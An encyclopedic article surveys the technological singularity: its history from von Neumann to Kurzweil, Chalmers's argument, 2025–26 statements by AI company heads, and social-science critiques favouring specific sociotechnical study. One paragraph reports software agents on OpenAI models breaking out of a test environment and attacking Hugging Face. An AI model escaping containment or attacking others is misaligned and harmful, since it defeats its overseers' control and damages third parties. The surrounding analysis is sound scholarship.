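# Social-science critiques of the technological singularity and the case for studying specific sociotechnical situations

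## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually through self-improving artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005. By 2026, the heads of some of the largest AI companies were using the word, or close equivalents, to describe the present. Many sociologists, anthropologists and historians of technology reject the idea, though not all of them reject the same part.

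### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of runaway progress is older than the computer. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find it in the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later predicted that the curve would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

The term "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. The only record of the conversation is this one-sentence paraphrase, which gives no mechanism or date and does not mention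 intelligent machines. It comes right after Ulam's recollection that von Neumann worried humanity might one day lose interest in science.

The British statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, and he began from the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep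 it under control, a condition that some quotations leave out. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word "singularity". The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints a 1983 magazine piece in which he predicted machines of greater than human intelligence and a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In physics, the singularity is the anomaly at a black hole's centre. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and the ability to predict break down there. Vinge's complaint was partly professional, since he wrote that a novelist who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead needed to put a nuclear war in between.

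Ten years later, Vinge (1993) presented the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that change would be fast. Natural selection tests changes in the world, whereas people can run through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Minds that ran such simulations faster still, he argued, would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals.

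Vinge also made the social argument that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage, so a law against superhuman machines only ensures that someone else gets them first. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will. But he allowed that it might be impossible. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, hardware progress might level off before machines reached superhuman intelligence, because engineers could not automate the design work that the trend required. The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

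Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) turned the claim into a general theory of history, in which a "law of accelerating returns" governs technology as a whole. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045, and he returned to the case in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Fisher and Severini call his position strong transformationalism because he treats the outcome as destiny. They contrast it with a weak form, which holds that a radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

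### Three claims under one name

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the most careful academic treatment of the subject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, passes on a taxonomy by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished three schools:

- Accelerating change, the school of Kurzweil: technology as a whole improves at an ever faster rate, along a curve regular enough to extrapolate.
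- Intelligence explosion, the school of Good: AI systems design better AI systems, and each improvement speeds the next.
- Event horizon, the school of Vinge: past a certain point people can no longer predict or understand what happens.

Writers often treat these claims as one, but each can be true while the others are false. Human engineers could go on inventing faster every decade without ever building a machine that designs its own successor. Vinge thought von Neumann had only this "normal progress" in mind, and that without superhuman minds it would end in a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. The intelligence explosion Good described could begin after fifty years without acceleration if one machine then became able to design a better one.

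An explosion also does not have to bring a horizon. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an online debate, pointed out that other creatures survive by modelling the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them, without understanding the rest. People might foresee some of what superhuman minds do in the same way. The horizon can also arise by itself. On Vinge's reading, von Neumann expected advanced technology alone to make the future unknowable. Acceleration and the horizon are even in tension. Kurzweil follows his curve past the 2040s to a time when intelligence reorganises the matter of the universe for computation, so he does not believe that forecasting stops.

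A further idea, the speed explosion, often travels with Good's. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the next takes half a year, and the total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

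for infinitely many doublings. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers says, though he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit. Speed and intelligence are separate quantities in any case. Machines could become a million times faster without becoming better thinkers, or better thinkers without becoming faster.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. Rising test scores support the claim that change is accelerating, but they do not show that a self-improvement loop has begun, let alone that prediction is about to fail.

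### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, if it exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, someone will build AI before long.
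2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. Superintelligence will therefore arrive within the sum of those periods, if no defeater stops it.

The time limits are deliberately loose: "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The conclusion therefore holds only if there are no defeaters, and it is much weaker than Kurzweil's dated predictions or Vinge's claim that the singularity is inevitable.

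Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will probably learn to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether such a system would be conscious. The second premise holds only if the method that first produces AI is extendible, meaning easy to improve. Machine learning probably is, but brain emulation may not be, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

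The third premise is Good's loop, written as an induction. The first system more intelligent than its creator exceeds it by some amount $\delta$. If that system and each of its successors can build a system more intelligent by at least $\delta$, a long enough series ends in superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most promising point for opponents to attack. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on by halves, the loop never stops, but the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent. A feedback loop is therefore not enough to produce an explosion. The thesis could also fail if intelligence correlates poorly with skill at design.

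Chalmers anticipates the objection that "intelligence" may not be one thing, and restates the argument without the word. The new version requires a self-amplifying capacity $G$, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. People must be able to build a system with more $G$ than they have, and a second capacity $H$, one that people care about, must rise when $G$ rises far enough. For example, $G$ might be programming ability and $H$ some kind of reasoning. This version does not assume a single scale of intelligence, but it leaves open whether $G$ and $H$ are correlated. Chalmers finds the correlation more plausible when $H$ is the capacity to do science than when it is the capacity to be happy.

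He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half, and in 2010 said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also listed other people's predicted dates. Good's date of 2000 had already passed by then, and Yudkowsky's early estimate of 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned, has passed since.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Fisher and Severini observe that the singularity movement went out of fashion, but technologists kept its assumptions under other names. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, which is close to what Chalmers calls AI. "Superintelligence" is what he calls AI++. "Recursive self-improvement" is a newer term for the process that drives Good's intelligence explosion.

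Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, revived the term in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), which opened with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and added that the approach to digital superintelligence had so far been much less weird than one would expect. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, interpreted the horizon as the point where AI begins to improve itself. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, described several loops running at once: AI improves research, research yields better AI and better robots, and the robots build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. This account adds physical production to Good's loop. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected to Altman's reassurance, arguing that things will go badly by default.

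In July 2026 Altman went further and told an interviewer that humanity was now in the singularity. Elon Musk wrote the same on X. Days earlier, software agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. For *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group whether the incident proved that the singularity had arrived. Jackson thought it did not, because the agents were still working on a task that people had given them, had not set their own goals or sustained themselves, and could be shut down by OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez also saw a problem with the gradual version of the claim, because every new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has begun. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 can turn out wrong, but it is harder to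 say what would count against a singularity that has already started and feels normal.

The most detailed recent case for the loop is *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the length of task AI models can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Large gaps remained in choosing goals. The code figures are the company's own, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise it reports in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. It thought the curves were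 unlikely to flatten for lack of research judgement, chips or electricity, because none that it could measure had yet begun to do so.

Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are compatible only because the term meant a closed loop without people in June but covered any growing contribution of AI to AI research in September. Anthropic had already reported such a contribution in its June figures, and it is fairly well documented, but the closed loop is still a forecast.

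In September, Amodei argued that the AI industry should slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed. Musk thought that companies might hold back products but that research was unlikely to slow. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In Chalmers's terms, he was asking lawmakers for a defeater. He wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, but he called a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. His position is a narrower form of Vinge's fatalism, in which societies can set the pace of AI development but cannot halt it.

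### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how people make science and technology, and how these and society affect each other. Its researchers tend to study their material directly, in laboratories, offices, clinics and archives.

Social-science critics usually accuse the singularity claim of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In a weaker form, the view is that technology influences society more than society influences technology. Scholars mostly apply the label to other people's views rather than their own.

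Many in STS prefer the idea of co-production, which holds that technology and social order form together and neither simply causes the other. For example, when a hospital introduces software to rank patients, the same process may settle both what the software does and what the staff count as urgent.

Four assumptions are in dispute.

- One intelligence. Good's loop needs a general capacity that machines can have more or less of, and that carries over from designing machines to everything else. Chalmers's restatement replaces the single capacity with a correlation between capacities, which somebody still has to demonstrate.
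- A self-driven technology. Vinge derived the singularity from competition that no law could restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, because new technologies follow money and regulation changes where the money is.
- One curve. Kurzweil extrapolates a single trend for technology as a whole, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, generalises in a similar way from four years of gains in coding, biology, physics and mathematics. Chalmers can do without the historical trend, but he needs returns that do not diminish too early.
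- One outcome for all societies. Von Neumann's remark concerned the whole human race and Altman writes of "humanity", as though the same change would reach a ministry in Oslo and a clinic in Lagos in the same form. Chalmers's four lines do not depend on this, but most predictions about what superintelligence would do to human life depend on it heavily, and it is the assumption that the social scientists Mareile Kaufmann and Julien Jeandesboz attack when they call for specificity in place of singularity.

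## The argument for specificity in place of singularity

The phrase "from singularity to specificity" comes from an article about politics whose target is wider than the technological singularity. In *Politics and 'the digital'*, Kaufmann and Jeandesboz (2016) object to social theories that treat computers, data and networks as one thing, "the digital", which brings a new epoch. The *European Journal of Social Theory* printed the article in 2017, in a special issue that the two edited. Kaufmann (2017) applied the argument to AI in *After Man?*, a short post published that February on the website of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). A note there describes the article as being "on the same topic". What the argument can prove depends a good deal on whether the topic is the same.

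### What singular accounts assume

Kaufmann and Jeandesboz find three assumptions in theories of epochal change: the digital stands outside politics and society, it drives change by itself, and the change is global and one-sided. In her post, Kaufmann finds three similar assumptions in both science and fiction, which have portrayed AI as one particular form of reason, digital technology as an autonomous driver of change, and the singularity as a revolution in a single direction.

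The assumption of externality treats technology as something that arrives in an existing society and acts on it from outside. *The Digital Constellation* (Berg, Rakowski and Thiel, 2020) notes that early political science literature on the internet often treated it as an external and monolithic factor. Kaufmann and Jeandesboz answer that nobody can separate the digital from the social, because people make digital things and give them meaning. In Kaufmann's example of prediction software, people supply the data and background knowledge and often choose which parameters go into the algorithm, so it is wrong to picture computers and humans as separate. This is the easiest of the three replies to accept, since it is hard to name a digital system that lacks these human contributions. But it concerns where a system comes from, and people can lose control of systems they have made.

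Kaufmann argues against autonomy, saying that humans and machines "co-produce the progression of society", so that neither dominates the other. Her evidence is a set of interviews with police officers and programmers about software that predicts crime. She describes how people's choices shape the predictions and how the predictions shape where the police go. Such interviews can show that influence runs both ways in one line of work, but they cannot measure which direction is stronger, which is the only point at issue in the weak form of technological determinism.

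The third assumption combines three ideas. In a *unilateral* transformation, technology acts on society but society does not act on technology. A *unidirectional* transformation, the term used in Kaufmann's post, has a single destination, and a *global* one reaches everybody. Kaufmann responds to all three by pointing to the variety of technology's effects. Forecasts of epidemics, elections and crime affect whether people get vaccinated, how they vote and where they park their cars, while side effects of digital technology, such as filter bubbles and fake news, make people doubt those forecasts. This variety is good evidence against a single effect but weaker evidence against a single direction, because different local effects can add up to a common trend. For example, cars changed farming, courtship and city planning in quite different ways, but the countries that adopted them still ended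 up with more paved road.

A theorist can also hold one of these assumptions without the others, as several German books on the digital society illustrate. Of the theorists whom Berg and colleagues review, the sociologist Dirk Baecker comes closest to the type that Kaufmann and Jeandesboz criticise. He announces a fourth media epoch, after that of the printing press, and derives the transformation of society from the inherent logic of digital technology. Armin Nassehi's theory is just as general, but it does not treat the digital as external to society. He begins by asking which problem digitalisation solves, and answers that modern society was already complex and full of regularities before computers, and that digital technology spread because it can find these patterns.

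Vinge's argument for the singularity has the same feature. Its driving force, competition, is social, yet it leads to a single outcome. Convincing Vinge that technology is part of society would therefore not give him a reason to expect a different future.

### Folds

Kaufmann and Jeandesboz propose to study the digital "in terms of folds within existing socio-technical configurations" rather than as an outside force. A configuration is an arrangement of people, rules and equipment. Folding a sheet of paper adds no paper, but it changes which points touch and which face away from each other. Similarly, a welfare office can link its files to those of the tax authority without changing who the applicant is or creating a new office or law. The link brings a tax inspector in another city closer to the applicant, while the clerk at the counter, who may have known the family for years, can drop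 out of the decision.

The metaphor of the fold has a history in French philosophy. Gilles Deleuze wrote a book about the fold in Leibniz's work, and Michel Serres compared time to a handkerchief, where points far apart on the flat cloth can touch when someone crumples it. Bruno Latour, who learned from Serres, used the idea in actor-network theory, which traces how people and things form networks in which both affect what happens. Pranz, in *Unfolding Actor-Network Theory*, explains Latour's notion through origami. Unfolding a paper figure reveals the network of creases that forms its blueprint, and a researcher can similarly unfold a technology to find hidden connections. Kaufmann and Jeandesboz seem to use "fold" in a similar sense.

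The word "fold" is useful because it leads researchers to ask who has come closer to whom and who has moved out of reach, whereas looking for impacts leads them to compare society before and after a technology. But the metaphor implies that society, like a folded sheet, is rearranged without gaining anything new. People who expect a singularity say that minds that outperform human ones are about to join society. Choosing a metaphor cannot settle whether advanced AI rearranges existing society or adds a new kind of participant.

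A fold can also be large or fast, because repeated folding is an exponential process. If anyone could fold a sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick 42 times, the stack would be about 440,000 kilometres high, further than the Moon.

### Affordances and the properties of the digital

The other half of the proposal is to treat the digital as an artefact with a set of affordances. The psychologist James Gibson developed this concept to describe what an environment makes possible for an animal. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler. *The Affordances of Place* (Nunes, 2019) quotes Gibson's description of an affordance as "equally a fact of the environment and a fact of behavior". Nunes stresses that an affordance comes from the fit between what the organism can do and what surrounds it, regardless of what the organism wants, so the ledge affords sitting even to an adult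 who would rather stand.

Kaufmann and Jeandesboz give social practice a larger role than Gibson does. They argue that it shapes the affordances and gives them meaning. On Gibson's view, an analyst who knows the technology and the abilities of its users could work out much of what the technology makes possible before visiting any particular office. If practice shapes the affordances themselves, the analyst has to observe how people use the technology in that office.

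They list eleven characteristics. The digital is numeric, countable, computable, material, storable, searchable, transferable, networkable, traceable, fabricated and interpreted. An online video has all of them:

- It is *numeric*, because the camera has turned light into numbers. Peters (2016), in *Digital*, puts the principle generally: people can reduce any real signal to digital symbols, at the price of some loss.
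- Its frames and its views are *countable*, and it is *computable*, so software can compress it, compare it with a list of banned files or estimate who will watch it to the end.
- It is *material*. The copies sit on machines that use electricity, in buildings that stand in some country and fall under its laws.
- It is *storable*, *searchable* and *transferable*. A copy can outlive the uploader's decision to delete it, a stranger can find it years later by typing a few words, and anyone can send it on without giving up their own copy.
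- It is *networkable*, since a platform can connect it with other videos and with the people who watched them, and *traceable*, since each viewing can leave a record that advertisers or investigators may later want.
- People *fabricated* it by choosing what to film and what to cut, and people *interpret* it. A teenager, a content moderator and a judge may each see something different in the same file.

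These characteristics are of three kinds. "Numeric" and "material" describe what a digital object is, the words ending in "-able" describe what somebody could do with it, and "fabricated" and "interpreted" describe what people have done or are doing. Kaufmann and Jeandesboz call them all affordances and conclude that the digital cannot be divorced from the social. This follows almost immediately from "fabricated" and "interpreted", which already refer to people. Searchability also supports the conclusion, with a little more argument, because a file is searchable only for those who have the index and permission to use it.

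Computability is the hardest case for advocates of specificity. As Peters recalls, Alan Turing showed in 1937 that even the most basic digital computer can solve any computable problem if it has enough time and memory. This is true of digital computers in any setting, so advocates of singular accounts are entitled to build on it.

Kaufmann argues that the numeric character of digital technologies limits the knowledge that machines can produce. Any such knowledge, she writes, "has to be calculable and captured in numbers", so software works with correlations and patterns, which then guide decisions such as where a police force sends its officers. Her point about decisions has held up better than her point about numbers. Peters lists sensory content, positions in space, intervals of time and instructions among the things that two symbols can encode, so the requirement of numbers excludes less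 than it seems to. Systems that calculate only with numbers now produce fluent prose. They are still limited by information that is lost or never recorded, and the step from a correlation to a decision is as open to question as it was in 2017.

### The cases in the special issue

Kaufmann and Jeandesboz discuss these affordances in relation to specific practices, which the other contributors to the special issue examine further. Aradau and Blanke write about predictive policing, and the remaining four articles cover data protection, extremist recruitment videos, political acclamation and the simulation of pandemics.

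*Digital, politics, and algorithms* (Bellanova, 2016) examines data protection, a set of legal, technical and conceptual tools that many people turn to in disputes over mass surveillance. Bellanova analyses it as a *dispositif*, Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of laws, institutions, techniques and ideas that together govern some part of life. He traces the emergence of "data protection by design and by default", which obliges engineers to build protection into a system and to make the protective setting the standard one. He concludes that governing through data first requires governing the data. This is probably the collection's best counterexample to externality, because a legal norm becomes part of a machine's specification and it is then hard to say where the law stops and the technology starts.

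Leander studies recruitment videos, a use of digital technology that has little to do with prediction. These videos are meant to persuade, so their makers and audience matter at least as much as any calculation. Dean writes about acclamation, in which a crowd publicly shows its assent to a ruler or a proposal. Crowds did this long before computers, so the digital version fits the idea of a fold much better than the idea of a new epoch. Opitz discusses pandemic simulations, in which a model can stand in for an outbreak that has not happened, so officials prepare for events they know only through software.

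The five subjects have little in common apart from digital technology, which is why the editors put them side by side. A claim about "the effect of the digital on politics" would have to apply to a legal safeguard, a propaganda film, a cheering crowd, an imaginary epidemic and a police patrol. But because the editors chose cases that differ, this variety cannot rule out a common pattern, such as the eleven characteristics they list themselves.

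### Two meanings of "singular"

Kaufmann opens her post by remarking that people refer to AI, digital technology and singularity in the singular, which she thinks is no coincidence. But "singular" and "singularity" mean different things here. A *singular* account treats AI as one thing with the same effect everywhere. A *singularity*, in mathematics, is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as $1/x$ does at $x = 0$. A function can have many such points, and the tangent function has infinitely many. Von Neumann's "essential singularity" was a mathematician's term for a breakdown, regardless of how many things break down.

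Andreas Reckwitz, another sociologist whom Berg and colleagues discuss, uses "singularity" in a third way, nearly the opposite of Kaufmann's. He describes a "society of singularities" in which the particular and the unique have come to count for more than the general. His "singular" is closer to what Kaufmann calls specific.

Kaufmann defines singularity as the idea that AI and digital technology "will exponentially take over the progression of society". This definition includes the runaway process, but her reasons count against the other meaning of singularity, that AI is a single thing with a single effect. She argues that AI takes different forms and has different effects in different settings. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman goes further and questions whether "AI" names a thing at all. Kaufmann's argument implies that AI has no single effect on society, but it does not rule out an intelligence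 explosion, which does not require AI to be the same everywhere.

AI may do different things in different settings, but that does not determine whether an intelligence explosion is possible. What uranium does also depends heavily on the setting. Glassmakers have coloured tableware with it and geologists use it to date rocks, but enough of it in the right arrangement will still sustain a chain reaction. An intelligence explosion would likewise need only one suitable setting, such as a laboratory where AI systems design better AI systems. Chalmers's restated argument requires a single capacity that amplifies itself, and is compatible with every other AI system in the world being a different kind of thing. Conversely, AI could work the same way everywhere without an explosion, since one model could do the same job in every country and never improve again.

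In the picture above Kaufmann's post, HAL, the rogue computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, represents the singularity. This confuses two ideas, because HAL turns on the crew of one spaceship but does not build a more intelligent successor.

A defender of specificity could respond by applying the argument to AI companies. Kaufmann holds that "intelligence" never forms outside social and political situations, and an AI company is one such situation. Its staff choose the tests, buy the chips and decide what counts as an improvement. If every cycle of Good's loop needs such decisions, people set its pace, and the explosion is much less likely. This would be an argument against the runaway process itself. But it depends on facts about AI laboratories, which interviews with police officers do not provide, and those facts are changing. In 2017 Kaufmann wrote that in many cases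 it was "still humans" who decided on the parameters. According to Anthropic's mid-2026 account, the human share of the work had shrunk greatly in writing code and less in choosing goals.

Co-production does not help much here either, because it concerns what causes a change and implies nothing about its speed. People and machines could jointly bring about a very sudden change.

The argument is far stronger against the predictions that usually accompany an intelligence explosion. A forecast that superintelligence will end disease, work or democratic politics for all of humanity assumes that one capability will have the same result in every society. Hospitals, employers and parliaments would have to take up the technology, and Kaufmann and Jeandesboz give good reasons to expect them to do so differently. Forecasters therefore need to explain which institutions would change and how, and few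 do. The spread of general-purpose models, which a company can sell to both hospitals and police forces, makes differences between settings less obvious than they were in 2017 but does not remove them.

Someone who expects superintelligence could reply that a sufficiently capable system would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it, so local arrangements would matter only until such a system existed. The disagreement is then about how much a machine's intelligence could achieve without the cooperation of the people and organisations around it. Kaufmann's examples cannot settle this, because they all come from systems that depended on such cooperation.

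### From specificities to constellations

Other researchers have worked along similar lines, though not always because they had read Kaufmann and Jeandesboz. *Mediated democracy* (Hofmann, 2019) treats democratic organisation and communication media as a "contingent constellation", meaning that they emerge together, make each other possible and could have developed differently. The concept of affordance is also still used in criminology, and a recent handbook of digital criminology co-edited by Kaufmann includes a chapter on it, *Affordances* (Wood and Arpke-Wales, 2025).

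Berg and colleagues offer the most developed parallel. They reject a one-sided relation of cause and effect between technology and society for much the same reasons as the 2017 article, which they do not cite. They separate three levels that the list of eleven characteristics does not distinguish. The lowest level consists of properties of digital data that stay constant across settings, above all that people can archive, network and algorithmically process the data. The middle level consists of affordances that people have realised in practice, such as communication from many senders to many receivers. The highest level consists of fairly stable social structures, such as the platform economy. A researcher who uses this division can accept that Turing's result holds everywhere and still deny that it determines what any society will do with computers.

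They apply the scheme to political representation. Digital networks make it easy to join in and communicate directly, which favours loosely organised parties such as the Pirate Party and Italy's Five Star Movement over traditional hierarchical parties. The same properties also let campaigns collect data on citizens, profile them and adjust what politicians do accordingly, without citizens having to say anything. Microtargeting, the tailoring of political messages to small groups of voters, takes different forms in the United States and Germany because political culture, the behaviour of elites and the law differ.

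Kaufmann recommends exploring the many "specificities" of particular situations. Berg and colleagues want to go further, because they worry that research on one platform at a time will narrow the view of digitalisation as a whole, and they insist that comprehensive statements remain possible. For example, they claim that digital interaction has developed affordances that strengthen a populist style of politics, and that platforms that depend on advertising help sustain it. They support this claim with an illustration drawn from other researchers' studies, so it is best read as a hypothesis that researchers could test by comparing countries.

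## Whether intelligence, or AI, is one thing

Forecasts of a singularity tend to assume that intelligence is a single quantity, which engineers or machines can keep raising, and that "AI" names a single thing. People often treat these as one assumption, but someone could accept either without the other. A psychologist might put people, parrots and chatbots on one scale of intelligence and still deny that a chatbot and a film recommender are the same technology. An engineer might think AI is one technology with many unrelated skills.

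### Definitions of general intelligence

If intelligence were a plain quantity like weight, people who want to build AGI should be able to agree on what they are building. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, compared definitions of AGI and human-level AI and found that they conflict. They trace the conflict to the concept itself. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time, as "healthy" does. Anyone who designs a test of intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities deserve to count. The definitions differ along eight dimensions:

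| Dimension | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | The system must manage physical tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house | Mental tasks are enough |
| Measurability | Only what someone can test belongs in the definition | The definition may refer to things nobody can measure, such as the combined intelligence of humanity |
| Process or outcome | The system must work like a human mind, or be conscious | Only results count |
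| Sociality | Testers watch the system among other agents | Testers examine it alone |
| Goals | Intelligence is skill at reaching given goals | It includes judging which goals are worth having |
| Tasks | Language comes first | Logic and mathematics come first |
| Generality | Breadth is essential | Breadth is optional |
| Common factor | AGI has a general factor like the one psychologists extract from human tests | The definition makes no use of such a factor |

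Each choice favours some people's priorities over others'. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unpaid work, such as nursing a dying parent at home, does not seem to count under this definition. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test that measures success in money even more directly, by requiring the machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

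Some researchers have tried to stay neutral. In "Levels of AGI", Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risk, and that somebody has to decide which risks matter. They also point out that "Levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks without explaining why.

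This is a good argument that people with different values will disagree about when AGI has arrived, but it has much less bearing on what machines will be able to do. Health is a thick concept too, and doctors can disagree about whether deafness is an illness, but their disagreement doesn't change how fast cholera spreads. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to a few technical experts and large companies choosing the values in these definitions for everybody else, not to the definitions containing values.

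### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence is situational, because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Improving the brain alone therefore achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone does not increase a factory's output. He doubted that a human brain would last more than a few days in the body of an octopus. He also noted that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language, and that people with exceptional IQs do not take over the world. Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole would eventually produce superhuman AI, but that no single AI could then build a better one, just as no single person can.

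Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because "all possible problems" includes worlds without any pattern, and the real world is full of patterns.

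He illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple method of learning the bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two-thirds. A cruder method always answers 73 per cent. No method beats it if the coin has exactly that bias, but it does poorly otherwise. Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a bias of 7 per cent. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one-third for every flip, but a person notices the cycle and predicts each flip with near certainty. None of these methods is best in every conceivable world, but Laplace's rule works in a wider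 range of likely worlds than the fixed answer, and a person works in a wider range still. That is enough to give "more general" a meaning, so this part of Chollet's case fails.

Yudkowsky replied to the situational argument by asking why it does not also apply to chimpanzees. They too depend on a body, an environment and a group, yet a related species has walked on the Moon. He also thought that little could be learned from the limits of human geniuses, because human brains differ so little in size and design. His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had worked out.

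AlphaGo Zero supports Chollet more than Yudkowsky allowed. A Go program needs nothing from the outside world except the rules, which also determine who has won, so it can play as many games as the hardware permits. Its whole situation is inside the computer. A program learning to run a hospital ward would have to wait for patients to recover or get worse. The example therefore shows that some situations are easy to copy and quick to learn from, not that situations don't matter.

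AI research lies somewhere between Go and the ward, because a programming error may show up in seconds while a large training run takes far longer. Yudkowsky partly allowed for such delays. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who had only computers to work with, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. Nobody has tested that figure, but the argument depends on quantities like it, and Chollet's position requires a factor close to 1.

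Chollet's description of AI systems as hyper-specialised in narrow tasks, such as playing Go or sorting images into 10,000 categories, was fair in 2017 but does not fit a language model that can translate, write software and answer exam questions. Yudkowsky expected intelligence to stop growing when a system ran out of matter and usable energy, but added that a limit is no comfort if it is high enough.

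### What benchmark scores have in common

Chalmers's restated argument does not require a complete theory of intelligence, as long as the self-amplifying capacity rises together with other capacities that people care about. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) similarly argues that intelligence need only exist in the fuzzy way that most concepts do. Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together is then an empirical question.

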